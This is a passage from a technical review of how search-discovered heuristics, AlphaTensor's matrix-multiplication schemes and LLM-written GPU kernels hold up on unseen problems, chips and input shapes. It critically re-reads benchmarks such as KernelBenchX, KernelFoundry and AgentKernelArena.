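where f(h, i) is the excess of rule h on list i, and the sum runs over all the lists. Only the best rule for each list counts. To select a set, EoH-S starts with the rule that has the lowest average excess, then repeatedly adds the rule that reduces F most. A rule that is poor on average can therefore earn a place by doing well on a few lists that the others handle badly.

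The search used only Weibull lists with a capacity of 100, but Liu and colleagues also tested the set of rules on five unseen families from BPPLib, a public library of packing problems. On four of them, the set barely improved on the ten best rules from two earlier systems. On the fifth, which contains hard instances, it cut the excess from 13.8% to 9.5%. The results do not include Best-Fit, so they don't show whether the set would beat the strongest simple rule.

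The scores also depend on knowing in advance which of the ten rules will do best on each list. In online packing every placement is final, so a user cannot pack a list ten times and keep the best result. The scores are therefore the best that a perfect selector could achieve.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Average Performance*, address a different weakness of such sets. Large groups of similar lists dominate the sum in F, so rules for rarer kinds are less likely to be included. Their system, DyCA, groups lists by how well different rules perform on them, then gives every group equal weight. Although the training data mixed uniform, Weibull and bimodal (two-peaked) size distributions without labels, the search produced one group of rules that did best on uniform lists, two that did best on Weibull lists and one that did best on bimodal lists.

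On new lists from these three distributions, DyCA's excess was 2.27%, compared with 2.33% for EoH-S and 2.78% for a single EoH rule. On BPPLib, which the search had not used, DyCA's excess was 10.84%, compared with 11.00% for EoH-S. As before, these scores are based on the best rule for each list, chosen in hindsight, and the comparison omits Best-Fit.

### Evolving the problems as well

A fixed training set limits what any of these systems can learn. *MOSAIC* (Gungordu, Xiong and Fekri, 2026) creates new problems during the search. It divides possible instances into a grid by two features, and keeps a specialist heuristic and up to three example instances in each occupied cell. It picks two specialists from distant parts of the grid and has a language model write a program that generates instances on which one beats the other. It then fits a decision tree to find which features predict the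 winner. The language model uses the comparison to write new heuristics, which replace the specialists in any nearby cells where they do better.

MOSAIC's experiments cover vehicle routing, the knapsack problem and the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities), but not bin packing. For the travelling salesman problem, the search started with cities placed uniformly at random, while three-quarters of the test instances had grid, ring or mixed layouts. With 200 cities and the newer of two language models, the best of MOSAIC's five heuristics gave tours 10.96% longer than optimal, compared with 14.05% for EoH-S. On 22 instances from TSPLIB, a public collection, the excess was 9.50% for MOSAIC and 10.84% for EoH-S. Taking the best of five is realistic because a user can compute five tours and keep the shortest.

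These families were absent from the initial data, but the search was designed to generate similar layouts and may have done so. The new instances seem to explain only part of the improvement. When Gungordu and colleagues kept the original instances fixed, the average gap to the optimum rose from 9.57% to 10.24%. Removing the grid raised it to 13.12%.

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task Evolution for Zero-Shot Cross-Problem Generalization Using LLMs*, withheld whole problem definitions from training. Their system, MECo, trains on four versions of vehicle routing, each with one extra constraint, such as delivery time windows or a route length limit. It keeps a population of heuristics for each version and combines populations whose heuristics work well on each other's problems. Finally, it selects four heuristics and tests them, without further search, on 12 other versions. Eleven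 of these combine several constraints, and one has none. Xie and colleagues ran a similar experiment on job-shop scheduling, which assigns operations to machines.

The main withheld tests of these later systems compare as follows, with lower values better in every row.

| System | Withheld targets | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstSpecHH | New combinations of seen packing features | 4.78% excess | 10.85% (Best-Fit) |
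| EoH-S | Hard BPPLib instances | 9.5% excess | 13.8% (earlier evolved rules) |
| DyCA | BPPLib | 10.84% excess | 11.00% (EoH-S) |
| MOSAIC | TSPLIB | 9.50% above optimal | 10.84% (EoH-S) |
| MECo | 12 other routing problems | Distance 22.11 | 22.55 (best earlier system) |
| MECo | 12 other scheduling problems | Completion time 1,474.4 | 1,487.3 (best earlier system) |

MECo's advantage is about 2% on routing and 1% on scheduling. The routing result is uncertain, because the difference of 0.44 is about as large as the variation between repeated searches. MECo's advantage is larger over the simple rule of always driving to the nearest customer that the constraints allow, which gave an average distance of 23.69 on the same withheld problems, about 7% more than MECo's heuristics. Nearly all the withheld problems combined constraints that had already appeared one at a time in the search, so the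 experiment does not show how the heuristics would perform under a new kind of constraint.

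## Matrix multiplication methods tuned for one chip

In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) used DeepMind's AlphaTensor system to search for fast ways to multiply matrices on one particular chip, then measured how much of the gain remained on another. This specialisation was deliberate, whereas nobody intended the evolved packing rules to work only on lists like their training data.

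### How a 4 × 4 block scheme saves multiplications

A program can cut a large matrix into blocks, then multiply and add the blocks as if they were single numbers. If it cuts each matrix into a 2 × 2 grid, the standard method takes eight block multiplications. The top right block of the result, for example, is A₁₁B₁₂ + A₁₂B₂₂. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen published a method that takes only seven. Two of the seven products are

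P = A₁₁(B₁₂ − B₂₂)

Q = (A₁₁ + A₁₂)B₂₂

Adding P and Q gives the top right block, because the two A₁₁B₂₂ terms cancel. Computing this block still takes two multiplications, so the saving comes from reusing P in the bottom right block and Q in the top left one.

Applying the method a second time, inside each block, gives a scheme for a 4 × 4 grid that uses 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of the standard 64 but requires more additions. In matrices of size 8,192, each block has 2,048 rows and columns, and multiplying two blocks takes about 4,000 times as much arithmetic as adding them. Based on arithmetic alone, the scheme should therefore be about 30% faster than the standard method. On an Nvidia V100 GPU, Fawzi and colleagues measured a gain of 4.3%. Additions probably take longer than their arithmetic suggests because the chip has to move whole blocks to and from memory.

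AlphaTensor searches for such schemes by playing a game. Each move adds one multiplication by specifying which blocks of the first matrix to combine, which blocks of the second to combine, and where to add the product. The game ends when the moves reproduce matrix multiplication exactly, so every finished game gives a provably correct algorithm. The system loses one point for each move, which trains it to finish in as few moves as possible. In ordinary arithmetic, it found no 4 × 4 scheme with fewer than 49 multiplications, but it found more than 14,000 different schemes with exactly 49. Choosing between them requires a criterion other than the number of multiplications.

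### Putting the chip into the reward

Fawzi and colleagues added the measured running time to the reward:

r′ = r + λb

Here r is the original reward of minus one point per move, b is a speed bonus at the end of the game, and λ is the weight of that bonus. In the supplement, Fawzi and colleagues define the bonus as

b = (running time of Strassen's method applied twice / running time of the new algorithm) − 0.8

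and set λ to 5. An algorithm as fast as Strassen's earns 1 point, and one that is 4% faster earns 1.2. Saving one multiplication is therefore worth as much as a 20-point gain in relative speed, so the bonus mostly decides between schemes with the same number of multiplications. The researchers switched it on only late in training, once the schemes had become short.

The researchers timed each correct algorithm on the target chip with matrices of size 8,192. At first the timings were too noisy to be useful. One algorithm's measured advantage over Strassen's method ranged from 4% to 11.6% across repeated runs, mainly because GPUs change their clock speed while running. Timing both methods in quick succession and using the ratio removed much of this variation. For the most promising algorithms, they took the median across as many as 17 servers.

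For the final results, Fawzi and colleagues fixed the GPU's clock speed and took the median of 200 runs, which had a standard deviation below 0.4 percentage points. The timings leave out the work of cutting the matrices into blocks and reassembling the result. Fawzi and colleagues argue that this step could take almost no time in a hand-written implementation. A program without one would gain less speed.

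### What happened on the other chip

The researchers ran separate searches for the V100 and for a TPU v2, one of Google's chips for machine learning, then tested both winners on both chips. These are the gains over standard multiplication at size 8,192:

| Method | On the V100 | On the TPU v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strassen's method applied twice | 4.3% | 6.6% |
| AlphaTensor, tuned for this chip | 8.5% | 10.3% |
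| AlphaTensor, tuned for the other chip | 4.4% | 2.8% |

Each algorithm still beat standard multiplication on the chip it wasn't tuned for, but by a smaller margin, and it lost the advantage it had gained from tuning. On the V100, the algorithm tuned for the TPU was no faster than Strassen's 50-year-old method, and on the TPU, the algorithm tuned for the V100 was clearly slower than Strassen's. A developer who needed one algorithm for both chips would still have done better with the one tuned for the TPU than with Strassen's, since it was about as fast on the V100 and faster on the TPU.

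The tuned algorithms use more additions than Strassen's method, which in theory should make them slower. They are faster because the extra additions happened to fall where the compiler, the software that translates the algorithm into instructions for the chip, could fuse operations efficiently, for example by merging a multiplication and the addition that follows it into one call. The algorithms are therefore specialised to a combination of chip and compiler, and a new compiler version might change which one is fastest. The GPU tests also used 32-bit numbers while the TPU tests used 16-bit ones, so the loss cannot be attributed to the hardware alone.

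Fawzi and colleagues' experiment shows how much of its speed advantage an algorithm tuned for one chip loses on the other. They did not train AlphaTensor on the average speed over both chips, so the experiment leaves open how well an algorithm tuned for both could have performed.

### Larger matrices

The gains carried over to matrices larger than those used in the search. On the V100, the algorithm tuned at size 8,192 was 23.9% faster than the standard method at size 20,480. Google DeepMind announced gains of 10 to 20% for large matrices, which is closer to the gains at the larger sizes than to the gain at the size used for tuning.

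Most of the increase on the V100 has little to do with tuning. Strassen's method also gains more at larger sizes, rising from 4.3% to 21.3%, as the saved multiplications come to outweigh the additions. AlphaTensor's lead over it shrank from 4.2 percentage points to 2.6. On the TPU the lead held up better, and there the researchers also ran a second search at size 16,384. The gains over standard multiplication were as follows:

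| Matrix size (TPU v2) | Strassen's method applied twice | Tuned at 8,192 | Tuned at 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 6.6% | 10.3% | 9.0% |
| 12,288 | 8.9% | 13.9% | 13.0% |
| 16,384 | 7.2% | 11.2% | 13.5% |
| 20,480 | 8.4% | 13.9% | 15.8% |

An algorithm tuned for the wrong size lost 1.3 points at 8,192 and 2.3 points at 16,384, but still beat Strassen's method. An algorithm tuned for the wrong chip lost 4.1 to 7.5 points. These algorithms would have looked robust in a test on several sizes, and only the test on a second chip showed how specialised they were. The tests included no matrices smaller than 8,192, where the additions should matter more.

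### Searching again on each device

AlphaTensor has to search for a whole algorithm again whenever the chip changes, and its main training run took a week. Auto-tuning is a less ambitious alternative. A programmer writes one general kernel with adjustable parameters, such as the block size, and a tuner searches for the best values on each device, so only the code has to be portable.

Ringlein and colleagues auto-tuned an attention kernel for both an A100 and an MI250 without changing its code. Adapting the leading hand-optimised library for Nvidia GPUs to the MI250 had meant rewriting more than 40% of it by hand. That library has about 70,000 lines, compared with 1,134 in the auto-tuned kernel. The kernel did need retuning for each GPU, since settings copied from the MI250 could slow it to 7% of its tuned speed on the A100.

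To limit the search, Ringlein and colleagues tuned only for sizes that are powers of two, which cut the number of possible parameter values from 790,000 to 768 per GPU. A text of 450 tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) uses the settings found for 512. The benchmarks also included batch sizes that are not powers of two, so the good results cover some input shapes that the tuner had not timed.

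Few developers auto-tuned their kernels in 2025. Ringlein and colleagues examined kernels written in Triton, a language for portable GPU code, in two popular programs for running language models. They found auto-tuning in 7 of the 57 in vLLM and none of the 13 in SGLang. One obstacle was that Triton's built-in tuner discarded its results when a program ended, so each run had to repeat the tuning. The researchers wrote a cache that stores the results.

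Retuning on every device does not help with input shapes that the tuner ignores. Hochgraf and Pai give the example of CLBlast, an open-source library whose default matrix-multiplication kernel is tuned on matrices of size 1,024. On a Mali-G71, a phone GPU, this kernel reached less than 15% of the best possible speed for some other shapes, such as a 512 × 4,096 matrix multiplied by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix.

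Switching to new settings for each matrix shape while a program runs is usually too slow, because the kernel has to be recompiled. On a Quadro P5000, an Nvidia workstation GPU, compiling took a median of 0.79 seconds, enough time to run the kernel nearly 900 times. Compiling every version in advance would have taken more than nine days.

### A few versions for many devices

Hochgraf and Pai propose a program with a few kernel variants as a compromise between one fixed kernel and constant retuning. They tested it on five GPUs. With five variants selected using measurements from those same GPUs, the program took 1.23 times as long as the best known kernel for each case. With five variants selected using a public database of results from other GPUs, it took 1.57 times as long. With 15 variants, the figures were 1.09 and 1.33.

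This directly measures the loss between seen and unseen targets, but it combines the effects of new devices and new input shapes. The public database holds timings for only one input shape per kernel, while the test covered up to 64 shapes per GPU. The same limitation applies to the finding that these programs matched device-by-device tuning on unfamiliar GPUs, because that tuning was CLBlast's, which also uses a single shape.

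Five variants chosen using data from five random devices came within 1.25 times the best known running time in about 20% of cases. With data from 71 devices, the share rose to 50%. All these figures hold only if the program always picks the fastest of its variants. Hochgraf and Pai leave to future work how to make that choice for an unfamiliar device or shape.

### Tuning algorithms written by a language model

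A tuner also needs a search algorithm to decide which settings to try next, and an automatic search can also design this algorithm. In *Automated Algorithm Design for Auto-Tuning Optimizers*, Willemsen, van Stein and van Werkhoven (2026) used OpenAI's o4-mini to write such algorithms for Kernel Tuner, an open-source auto-tuning program. An evolutionary loop repeatedly kept the four best algorithms and used the model to generate 12 new ones based on them. Each run made 100 requests to the model.

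Over-specialisation does less harm in Kernel Tuner than in AlphaTensor because Kernel Tuner measures each setting it tries on the user's own GPU. A search algorithm better suited to other GPUs may waste time or miss the best setting, but it cannot make a slow setting appear fast.

The experiment used four kernels, which were dedispersion (correcting radio signals from space), convolution (filtering images), hotspot (simulating heat in a processor) and matrix multiplication. Scores on an AMD MI250X, an Nvidia A100 and an Nvidia A4000 guided the search. The test GPUs were an AMD W6600, an AMD W7800 and an Nvidia A6000. This gave 12 kernel-GPU pairs for the search and 12 unseen pairs for testing. All four kernels appear in both groups, so the split tests transfer to new GPUs but not to new kernels. The researchers had already measured every setting for all 24 pairs, so they could replay a tuning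 session in seconds or minutes instead of running it for hours or days.

At any moment in a session, an algorithm's score is

(baseline − found) / (baseline − optimum)

where "found" is the running time of the best setting so far, "baseline" is what random search would have found by then, and "optimum" is the best that exists. If random search has reached 12 milliseconds, the algorithm 10.5 and the optimum is 10, the score is 0.75. Willemsen and colleagues average this score over the session and then over all the targets. Zero means no better than random search.

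They generated two algorithms for each kernel, one with a description of the kernel's parameters and constraints in the prompt and one without. All eight clearly beat random search, with average scores between 0.37 and 0.52 over the 24 targets. The next table compares each algorithm's performance on its intended kernel with that of the six algorithms meant for other kernels.

| Kernel | Aimed at it, without description | Aimed at it, with description | Mean of the six others |
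|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 0.219 | 0.176 | 0.195 |
| Dedispersion | 0.526 | 0.695 | 0.476 |
| Matrix multiplication | 0.564 | 0.719 | 0.468 |
| Hotspot | 0.493 | 0.404 | 0.538 |

Specialisation worked well for dedispersion and matrix multiplication, but both algorithms specialised for hotspot did worse on it than those specialised for other applications. The paper's abstract attributes an average improvement of 30.7% to application-specific information, but that figure covers only the five algorithms that improved. Across all eight, the average rises from 0.419 to 0.475, or about 13%.

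It is harder to tell how much performance dropped between the seen and unseen GPUs, because Willemsen and colleagues give no separate averages for the two groups. They conclude from a plot of the individual results that the algorithms generalise well beyond the GPUs used in the search. Their main result, a 72.4% improvement over three human-designed algorithms, pools all 24 targets, half of which had been used to guide the search. They also chose the two algorithms for this comparison by their scores on the same 24 targets, so the selection depended partly on results from the unseen GPUs.

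The comparison is fair in one respect, because two of the three human-designed algorithms had seven days of tuning on the same targets that guided the search. The advantage over the stronger of these, a genetic algorithm, was 0.126 points, or about a third, but the genetic algorithm did better on hotspot. The data are public, so anyone could calculate the averages for the 12 unseen targets separately.

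## Kernels written by language models and run on six GPUs

Auto-tuning can adapt a kernel to a new GPU only if the kernel has adjustable settings and someone runs the tuner. A language model that writes a whole kernel may fix the block size in the code, which the kernel then uses on every GPU. In tests, such kernels achieve much larger speedups on some GPUs than on others. It is hard to tell how much of this difference comes from the kernels, because speedup also depends on how fast the baseline runs on each GPU.

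### Why one block size does not suit every GPU

A GPU contains many small processors that work in parallel. Its main memory is large but slow, so each processor copies the data it needs into a small, fast on-chip memory and works on it there. GPUs differ in the number and speed of their processors, their memory bandwidth (how much data the main memory delivers per second), and the amount of on-chip memory each processor has.

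Suppose a kernel multiplies two matrices of 16-bit numbers, and each processor computes one block of the result with b rows and b columns. At every step it loads b numbers from each matrix, or 4b bytes, and performs 2b² operations. That is b/2 operations per byte, so larger blocks need less data from main memory per operation, but they take up more on-chip memory. If the kernel loads 64 steps' worth of data at a time and holds three such loads, so that new data can arrive while it calculates, it needs 768b bytes of on-chip memory.

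Now take two invented GPUs that can each perform 100 trillion operations per second. GPU A's main memory delivers 2 trillion bytes per second, so the kernel needs at least 50 operations per byte to keep the processors busy. GPU B's memory is twice as fast, so 25 are enough. Each processor has 128 KB of on-chip memory on GPU A, but only 64 KB on GPU B. Ignoring caches, the kernel performs as follows:

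| Block size | Operations per byte | On-chip memory needed | Speed on GPU A | Speed on GPU B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 32 | 48 KB | 64% of peak | 100% of peak |
| 128 | 64 | 96 KB | 100% of peak | Does not fit |

The best block size for GPU A fails on GPU B, and the best one for GPU B leaves a third of GPU A's capacity unused.

The number of processors matters too. A 2,048-by-2,048 result splits into 256 blocks of 128 by 128. If each processor handles one block at a time, a GPU with 128 processors finishes in two rounds. A GPU with 200 processors also needs two rounds, because 56 blocks remain after the first, so the extra 72 processors save no time.

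Chips also differ in design. *KernelEvolve* (2025), a paper from Meta about its system for generating kernels, notes that AMD's GPUs have a large shared cache and so need different block sizes from Nvidia's GPUs. New generations from one maker can differ just as much. Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, for example, have a unit that copies blocks of data while the processors keep calculating, and a kernel has to be restructured to benefit from it.

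### The KernelBenchX results

*KernelBenchX* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of generating Triton kernels with language models. In some, the model wrote its code once, while in others it could revise the code after errors. The 176 tasks fell into 15 categories, from simple formulas applied to each number separately, to matrix multiplication and combinations of several operations. About 140 of the 880 attempts gave correct results, both on ordinary inputs and on inputs with a few extreme values.

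Wang and colleagues timed the correct kernels on six Nvidia GPUs: the RTX 4090, RTX 5090, A100, H20, H800 and L20. They calculated speedups relative to PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, which they timed separately on each GPU. For each kernel, they divided its speedup on its best GPU by its speedup on its worst. This ratio had a median of 2.15, a mean of 2.73 and a maximum of 21.4. For example, a kernel with a speedup of 1.5 on its best GPU and 0.7 on its worst would have a ratio of about 2.1.

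This ratio is a range, although the paper's abstract calls it a variance. Ranges grow with the number of GPUs tested. If a kernel's speedups vary independently between GPUs and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a median ratio of 2.15 across six GPUs implies a standard deviation of about 30%. With the same variation, a test on two GPUs would give a median ratio of about 1.3. Ratios from tests on different numbers of GPUs are therefore not comparable.

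The median speedup over PyTorch across all measurements was 1.0008, so a typical kernel was about as fast as PyTorch. The share of correct kernels that were slower than PyTorch ranged from 18% on the A100 to 76% on the L20.

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark of 250 tasks that many later studies reuse, found a smaller difference of the same kind. On the 100 tasks that combine several operations, kernels written by the model DeepSeek R1 were correct and faster than PyTorch in 36% of cases on an L40S GPU. The same kernels reached 47% on an A10G. For single operations, the kernels that beat PyTorch on the L40S had similar speedups on other GPUs.

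### When the baseline changes with the device

Wang and colleagues conclude that correct kernels are often specific to certain hardware. The kernels' speedups alone cannot establish this, because PyTorch's speed also changes between GPUs. For many operations, PyTorch calls expert-optimised libraries, which may suit some GPUs better than others.

The following example compares a kernel's results on one GPU with two possible results on another:

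| | Baseline time | Kernel time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| First GPU | 15 ms | 10 ms | 1.5 |
| Second GPU, if only the baseline improves | 8 ms | 10 ms | 0.8 |
| Second GPU, if only the kernel gets worse | 15 ms | 18.75 ms | 0.8 |

In both cases the speedup falls from 1.5 to 0.8, a best-to-worst ratio of about 1.9, even though the kernel in the first case runs exactly as fast as before. PyTorch is the better choice on the second GPU either way, so the speedup is the right figure for choosing between them, but it doesn't show whether the kernel is badly suited to that GPU.

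The gap between the A100 and the L20 could have either cause. Most of the kernels might use block sizes that suit the L20 poorly, or PyTorch might be closer to the L20's limits and leave less room for improvement. Running times would help to separate the two explanations, as would the share of each GPU's capacity that a kernel uses. For a kernel limited by memory, that share is

bytes moved / (running time × peak memory bandwidth)

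A kernel that moves 1 GB in 1 millisecond on a GPU with a peak bandwidth of 2,000 GB per second uses half of that bandwidth. Wang and colleagues calculate this share and a similar share of the peak arithmetic rate, but they base their cross-GPU ratios on speedup. The shares are approximate because they take the number of bytes from an idealised version of each task.

If a kernel does run worse on some GPUs, this does not prove that a search overfitted to the others. None of the five methods was designed to take hardware information as input. Wang and colleagues write that the methods with repeated revisions received only compilation errors and failed correctness tests as feedback, so speed on a particular GPU did not guide the revisions. It is more likely that the kernel runs worse because the models chose block sizes and other settings without knowing which GPU would run the code, and Wang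 and colleagues give the same explanation.

Kernels made in other ways also perform unevenly. *From hand-tuned to generated* (2026), by engineers at the software company Red Hat, compares hand-written, compiler-generated and model-written kernels on four GPUs from two makers. It reports absolute performance, which does not depend on a baseline. On one consumer GPU, a kernel from Helion, a tool that automatically tunes its code for each GPU, reached only 27 trillion operations per second, while the alternatives exceeded 150 trillion. Model-written kernels were generally 20 to 50% slower than the tuned ones at matrix multiplication, but on one data-centre GPU, a model-written kernel for normalising data was 2.6 times as fast as any alternative.

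### Published kernels measured on another GPU

Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer used language models to evolve kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming language. In *KernelFoundry*, Wiedemann, Leboutet and colleagues (2026) re-measured some of its published kernels to compare them with their own system. The original speedups were measured on an H100, a data-centre GPU, and the new ones on an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU. Each set contained 20 KernelBench tasks.

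| Task set | Average speedup, H100 | Average speedup, A6000 | Faster than PyTorch, H100 | Faster than PyTorch, A6000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 1.42 | 1.01 | 14 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Combined operations | 1.59 | 1.61 | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

On single operations, nearly all of the average gain disappeared. On combined operations, the average speedup hardly changed, although thirteen individual speedups rose and seven fell. The speedup of one kernel that combined a convolution with four other steps rose from 1.39 to 2.33, while that of another that combined a matrix multiplication with three other steps fell from 1.71 to 0.78. An average over tasks can therefore hardly change even when results on individual tasks change a lot.

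Wiedemann and colleagues warn that the original and new figures are not directly comparable, because PyTorch's running times depend on the hardware. They also used their own timing procedure, so the GPU may not be the only difference. The drop from 1.42 to 1.01 is consistent with over-specialisation to the H100, but also with PyTorch's single operations being better optimised for the A6000.

The timing procedure alone can greatly change a measured speedup. Wiedemann and colleagues re-measured another set of published kernels that included backward passes, which calculate how to adjust a network during training. They timed each backward kernel on its own, but their timings of the PyTorch version had to include the overhead of automatic differentiation. For one task, they measured a speedup of 9.7, compared with 1.2 in the original study. They acknowledge that their method produces high speedups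 for backward passes.

Wiedemann and colleagues tested the AI CUDA Engineer's fastest published kernel for each of 229 tasks, using stricter limits on numerical error than the original study, and 53 failed. They chose their 40 tasks from those whose kernels passed, so the speedups in the table exclude the kernels that failed.

### Swapping kernels between two GPUs

Wiedemann and colleagues also ran an experiment that needs no baseline. Their system, KernelFoundry, evolves kernels using measured running times and a description of the GPU. They ran it separately on two Intel GPUs. The Arc B580 is a standalone graphics card, and the Arc 140V is built into a laptop processor. For each of 20 tasks that combine several operations, they timed both resulting kernels on both GPUs.

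On both the Arc 140V and the B580, the kernel evolved on that GPU was faster than the one evolved on the other in 14 of the 20 tasks. Its average advantage was 54% on the Arc 140V and 11% on the B580. The largest difference was for a kernel that performs convolution, scaling and taking a minimum. On the Arc 140V, the version evolved on the B580 took 0.454 milliseconds, more than five times as long as the version evolved on the Arc 140V.

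These averages combine specialisation with luck, since each search ran only once per GPU and may have missed a good kernel. The individual running times allow a rough separation. Counting differences of less than about 5% as ties, the 20 tasks divide as follows:

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Each kernel faster on the GPU where it evolved | 3 |
| One kernel faster on its own GPU, tie on the other | 6 |
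| Ties on both GPUs | 4 |
| The same kernel faster on both GPUs | 7 |

Only the three tasks in the first row show a trade-off, in which a user of both GPUs would need two kernels to get the best speed on each. In the six tasks in the second row, one of the two kernels performed well on both GPUs. For example, the convolution kernel evolved on the Arc 140V was five times as fast as the other kernel on that GPU and practically equal to it on the B580. In the seven tasks in the last row, one search found a better kernel than the other.

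In 17 of the 20 tasks, testing every finalist on both GPUs would therefore have found a kernel within about 5% of the better one on each GPU. Repeating the search several times on the same GPU would show how much the results vary by chance, and so how much of the remaining difference is due to the hardware.

### Chips from different makers

Other benchmarks cover a wider range of hardware by having the model write a new kernel for each chip. They test whether the model can write kernels for different chips, not whether one kernel works on several.

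*MultiKernelBench* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models on 285 tasks for an Nvidia GPU, a Huawei Ascend chip and a Google TPU, each programmed in its own language. With one attempt per task, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 47.0% of the tasks on the Nvidia GPU, 8.4% on the TPU and 2.1% on the Huawei chip. DeepSeek R1 came first on the Nvidia GPU, with 52.6%, but last on the TPU, with 2.8%, so a ranking based on the Nvidia GPU would have poorly predicted the ranking on the TPU.

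Most of these failures had little to do with the chips' speed or memory. The models often called functions that did not exist in Huawei's language, probably because they had seen little code written in it. When Wen and colleagues included an example of a similar kernel in the prompt, three models that had solved no matrix multiplication tasks on the Huawei chip solved 24 to 35% of them. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the pass rates are out of date. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Huawei's chips, also criticises MultiKernelBench's Huawei tasks for their limited detail, which it attributes to covering three platforms.

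Using one language for all chips removes part of this problem. In *KernelGenBench*, Zang, Tao and colleagues (2026) had models write Triton kernels for 110 PyTorch operations on six platforms, including some from Nvidia and several Chinese makers. The coding agent Claude Code, using the model Opus 4.6, wrote correct kernels for 83 to 96% of the operations on every platform. Its average speedup was 0.80 to 0.89 on five platforms but 0.18 on the sixth, whose maker is anonymous. Another agent, AutoKernel, using the model GLM-5.0, wrote correct kernels for 87% of the operations on Nvidia's A100 but 25% on chips from Iluvatar CoreX. A portable language therefore did not guarantee correct or fast kernels. The speedups cover only the operations that each agent solved on each platform, so they are based on slightly different sets of tasks.

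Meta's KernelEvolve system has produced correct kernels much more consistently. It searches for kernels using measurements from the target chip and a library of notes about the hardware. For each of 160 basic PyTorch operations, it produced correct kernels on all three of an Nvidia H100, an AMD MI350 and Meta's own MTIA v3 chip.

To test speed, Meta's researchers generated kernels for a one-dimensional convolution that its advertising models use heavily, and compared them with two PyTorch baselines. One called the convolution directly. The other used a common trick, rearranging the data so that PyTorch could call a faster two-dimensional routine. These are the speedups for the array sizes that Meta uses in production:

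| Chip | Over the direct version | Over the rearranged version |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 1.77 | 1.35 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2.30 | 1.62 |
| AMD MI300 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| AMD MI350 | 2.54 | 1.06 |
| Meta MTIA v3 | 6.54 | 4.71 |

The choice of baseline changes the ranking of the chips. The MI350 has the second-largest speedup over the direct version but the smallest over the rearranged one, although the kernel's running time is the same in both comparisons. The large gains on the MTIA chip are partly due to a weak baseline, since *KernelEvolve* describes the libraries for such custom chips as less mature than Nvidia's. A caption in the paper gives the largest speedup as 6.22 instead of 6.54, but this does not affect the comparison.

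Meta's KernelEvolve generates and tests kernels for each chip in advance, so no single kernel has to work well on every chip. The production system uses the fastest generated kernel, or the chip maker's own library if that is faster. A generated kernel can be slower than the library even on its intended chip when the input shape changes.

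## GPU programs tested on input shapes the agent never saw

A kernel that works only on the shapes in its test file can fail even if the hardware never changes, because input shapes can change with every request. In a language model, for example, the number of rows in many arrays depends on how many users are waiting and how long their texts are.

### The AgentKernelArena protocol

*AgentKernelArena* (Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens to kernels written by AI coding agents. The benchmark, built at AMD, has 196 tasks of three kinds. Some use HIP, AMD's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA.

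| Kind of task | Tasks | What the agent starts from | Best mean speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIP-to-HIP | 24 | A working HIP kernel | 6.69 |
| Triton-to-Triton | 148 | A working Triton kernel, mostly from vLLM | 2.13 |
| PyTorch-to-HIP | 24 | PyTorch code, with no kernel | 6.89 |

The first and last kinds cover the same 24 operations, which allows a comparison of improving a kernel with writing one from scratch. A few tasks with very large gains dominate the means. The agent with a mean speedup of 2.13 on the Triton tasks achieved 1.95 or less on nine-tenths of them.

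The benchmark tested Cursor Agent with five models, Claude Code with two and OpenAI's Codex with one. Each of the eight combinations attempted every task three times on an AMD MI300X, with an hour per attempt, and was told to produce up to three versions of the kernel. The agents could read the test scripts, including the input shapes. In a blog post about the benchmark, Younesian and colleagues show the shapes for one Triton task: 32 × 128, 64 × 512, 128 × 1,024, 256 × 2,048 and 512 × 4,096. Every dimension is a power of two, so a kernel that worked only for powers of two would pass these tests.

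For the test on unseen shapes, a language model read each task's code and proposed eight new input configurations from six categories:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Boundary cases | A batch of one, or a dimension equal to the block size |
| Larger inputs | Main dimension at least two to four times as large |
| Smaller inputs | Main dimension reduced by similar factors |
| Awkward sizes | 37, 131 or 4,003 |
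| Lopsided arrays | 1 × 65,536 |
| Realistic inputs | Shapes from language models in use |

A script then put the same eight configurations into two copies of the task, one with the original code and one with the agent's kernel. It compiled both, checked their outputs and timed them. The original was included because some kernels were never meant to handle every shape, and an agent should not lose credit for a limit the original code already had.

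### Conditional correctness and the generalisation gap

Each task has one of four outcomes. Suppose an agent's 24 tasks turn out as follows:

| Original code | Agent's kernel | Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | Both pass | 18 |
| Passes | Fails | Regression | 2 |
| Fails | Fails | Both fail | 3 |
| Fails | Passes | Improvement | 1 |

Conditional correctness is the share of tasks the original handles that the agent's kernel also handles. Here it is 18 / (18 + 2), or 90%. The plain pass rate would be 19 out of 24, or 79%, because it also counts the three tasks that both the original and the agent's kernel fail.

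For the tasks in the first row, Younesian and colleagues also compare speed:

generalisation gap = (seen speedup − unseen speedup) / seen speedup

If the mean speedup is 4.0 on seen shapes and 3.0 on unseen ones, the gap is 0.25, meaning the kernels lost a quarter of their speedup. If the mean on unseen shapes is 5.0 instead, the gap is −0.25.

A single shape can decide a task's outcome because the benchmark counts a kernel as correct only if it gives correct answers on every configured shape. A kernel that handles seven of the eight new configurations would therefore count as a regression. If the original kernel fails on one configuration, the task is excluded from conditional correctness, even if the agent's kernel has broken several others. Scoring each configuration separately would avoid both problems.

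### Results for the three kinds of task

The ranges below cover the eight combinations of agent and model.

| Kind of task | Conditional correctness | Speedup on unseen shapes |
|---|---|---|
| HIP-to-HIP | 93.6 to 100% | Higher than on seen shapes for most combinations |
| Triton-to-Triton | 90.9 to 99.4% | Within 10% of the speedup on seen shapes |
| PyTorch-to-HIP | 59.7 to 90.3% | Higher for the kernels that still worked |

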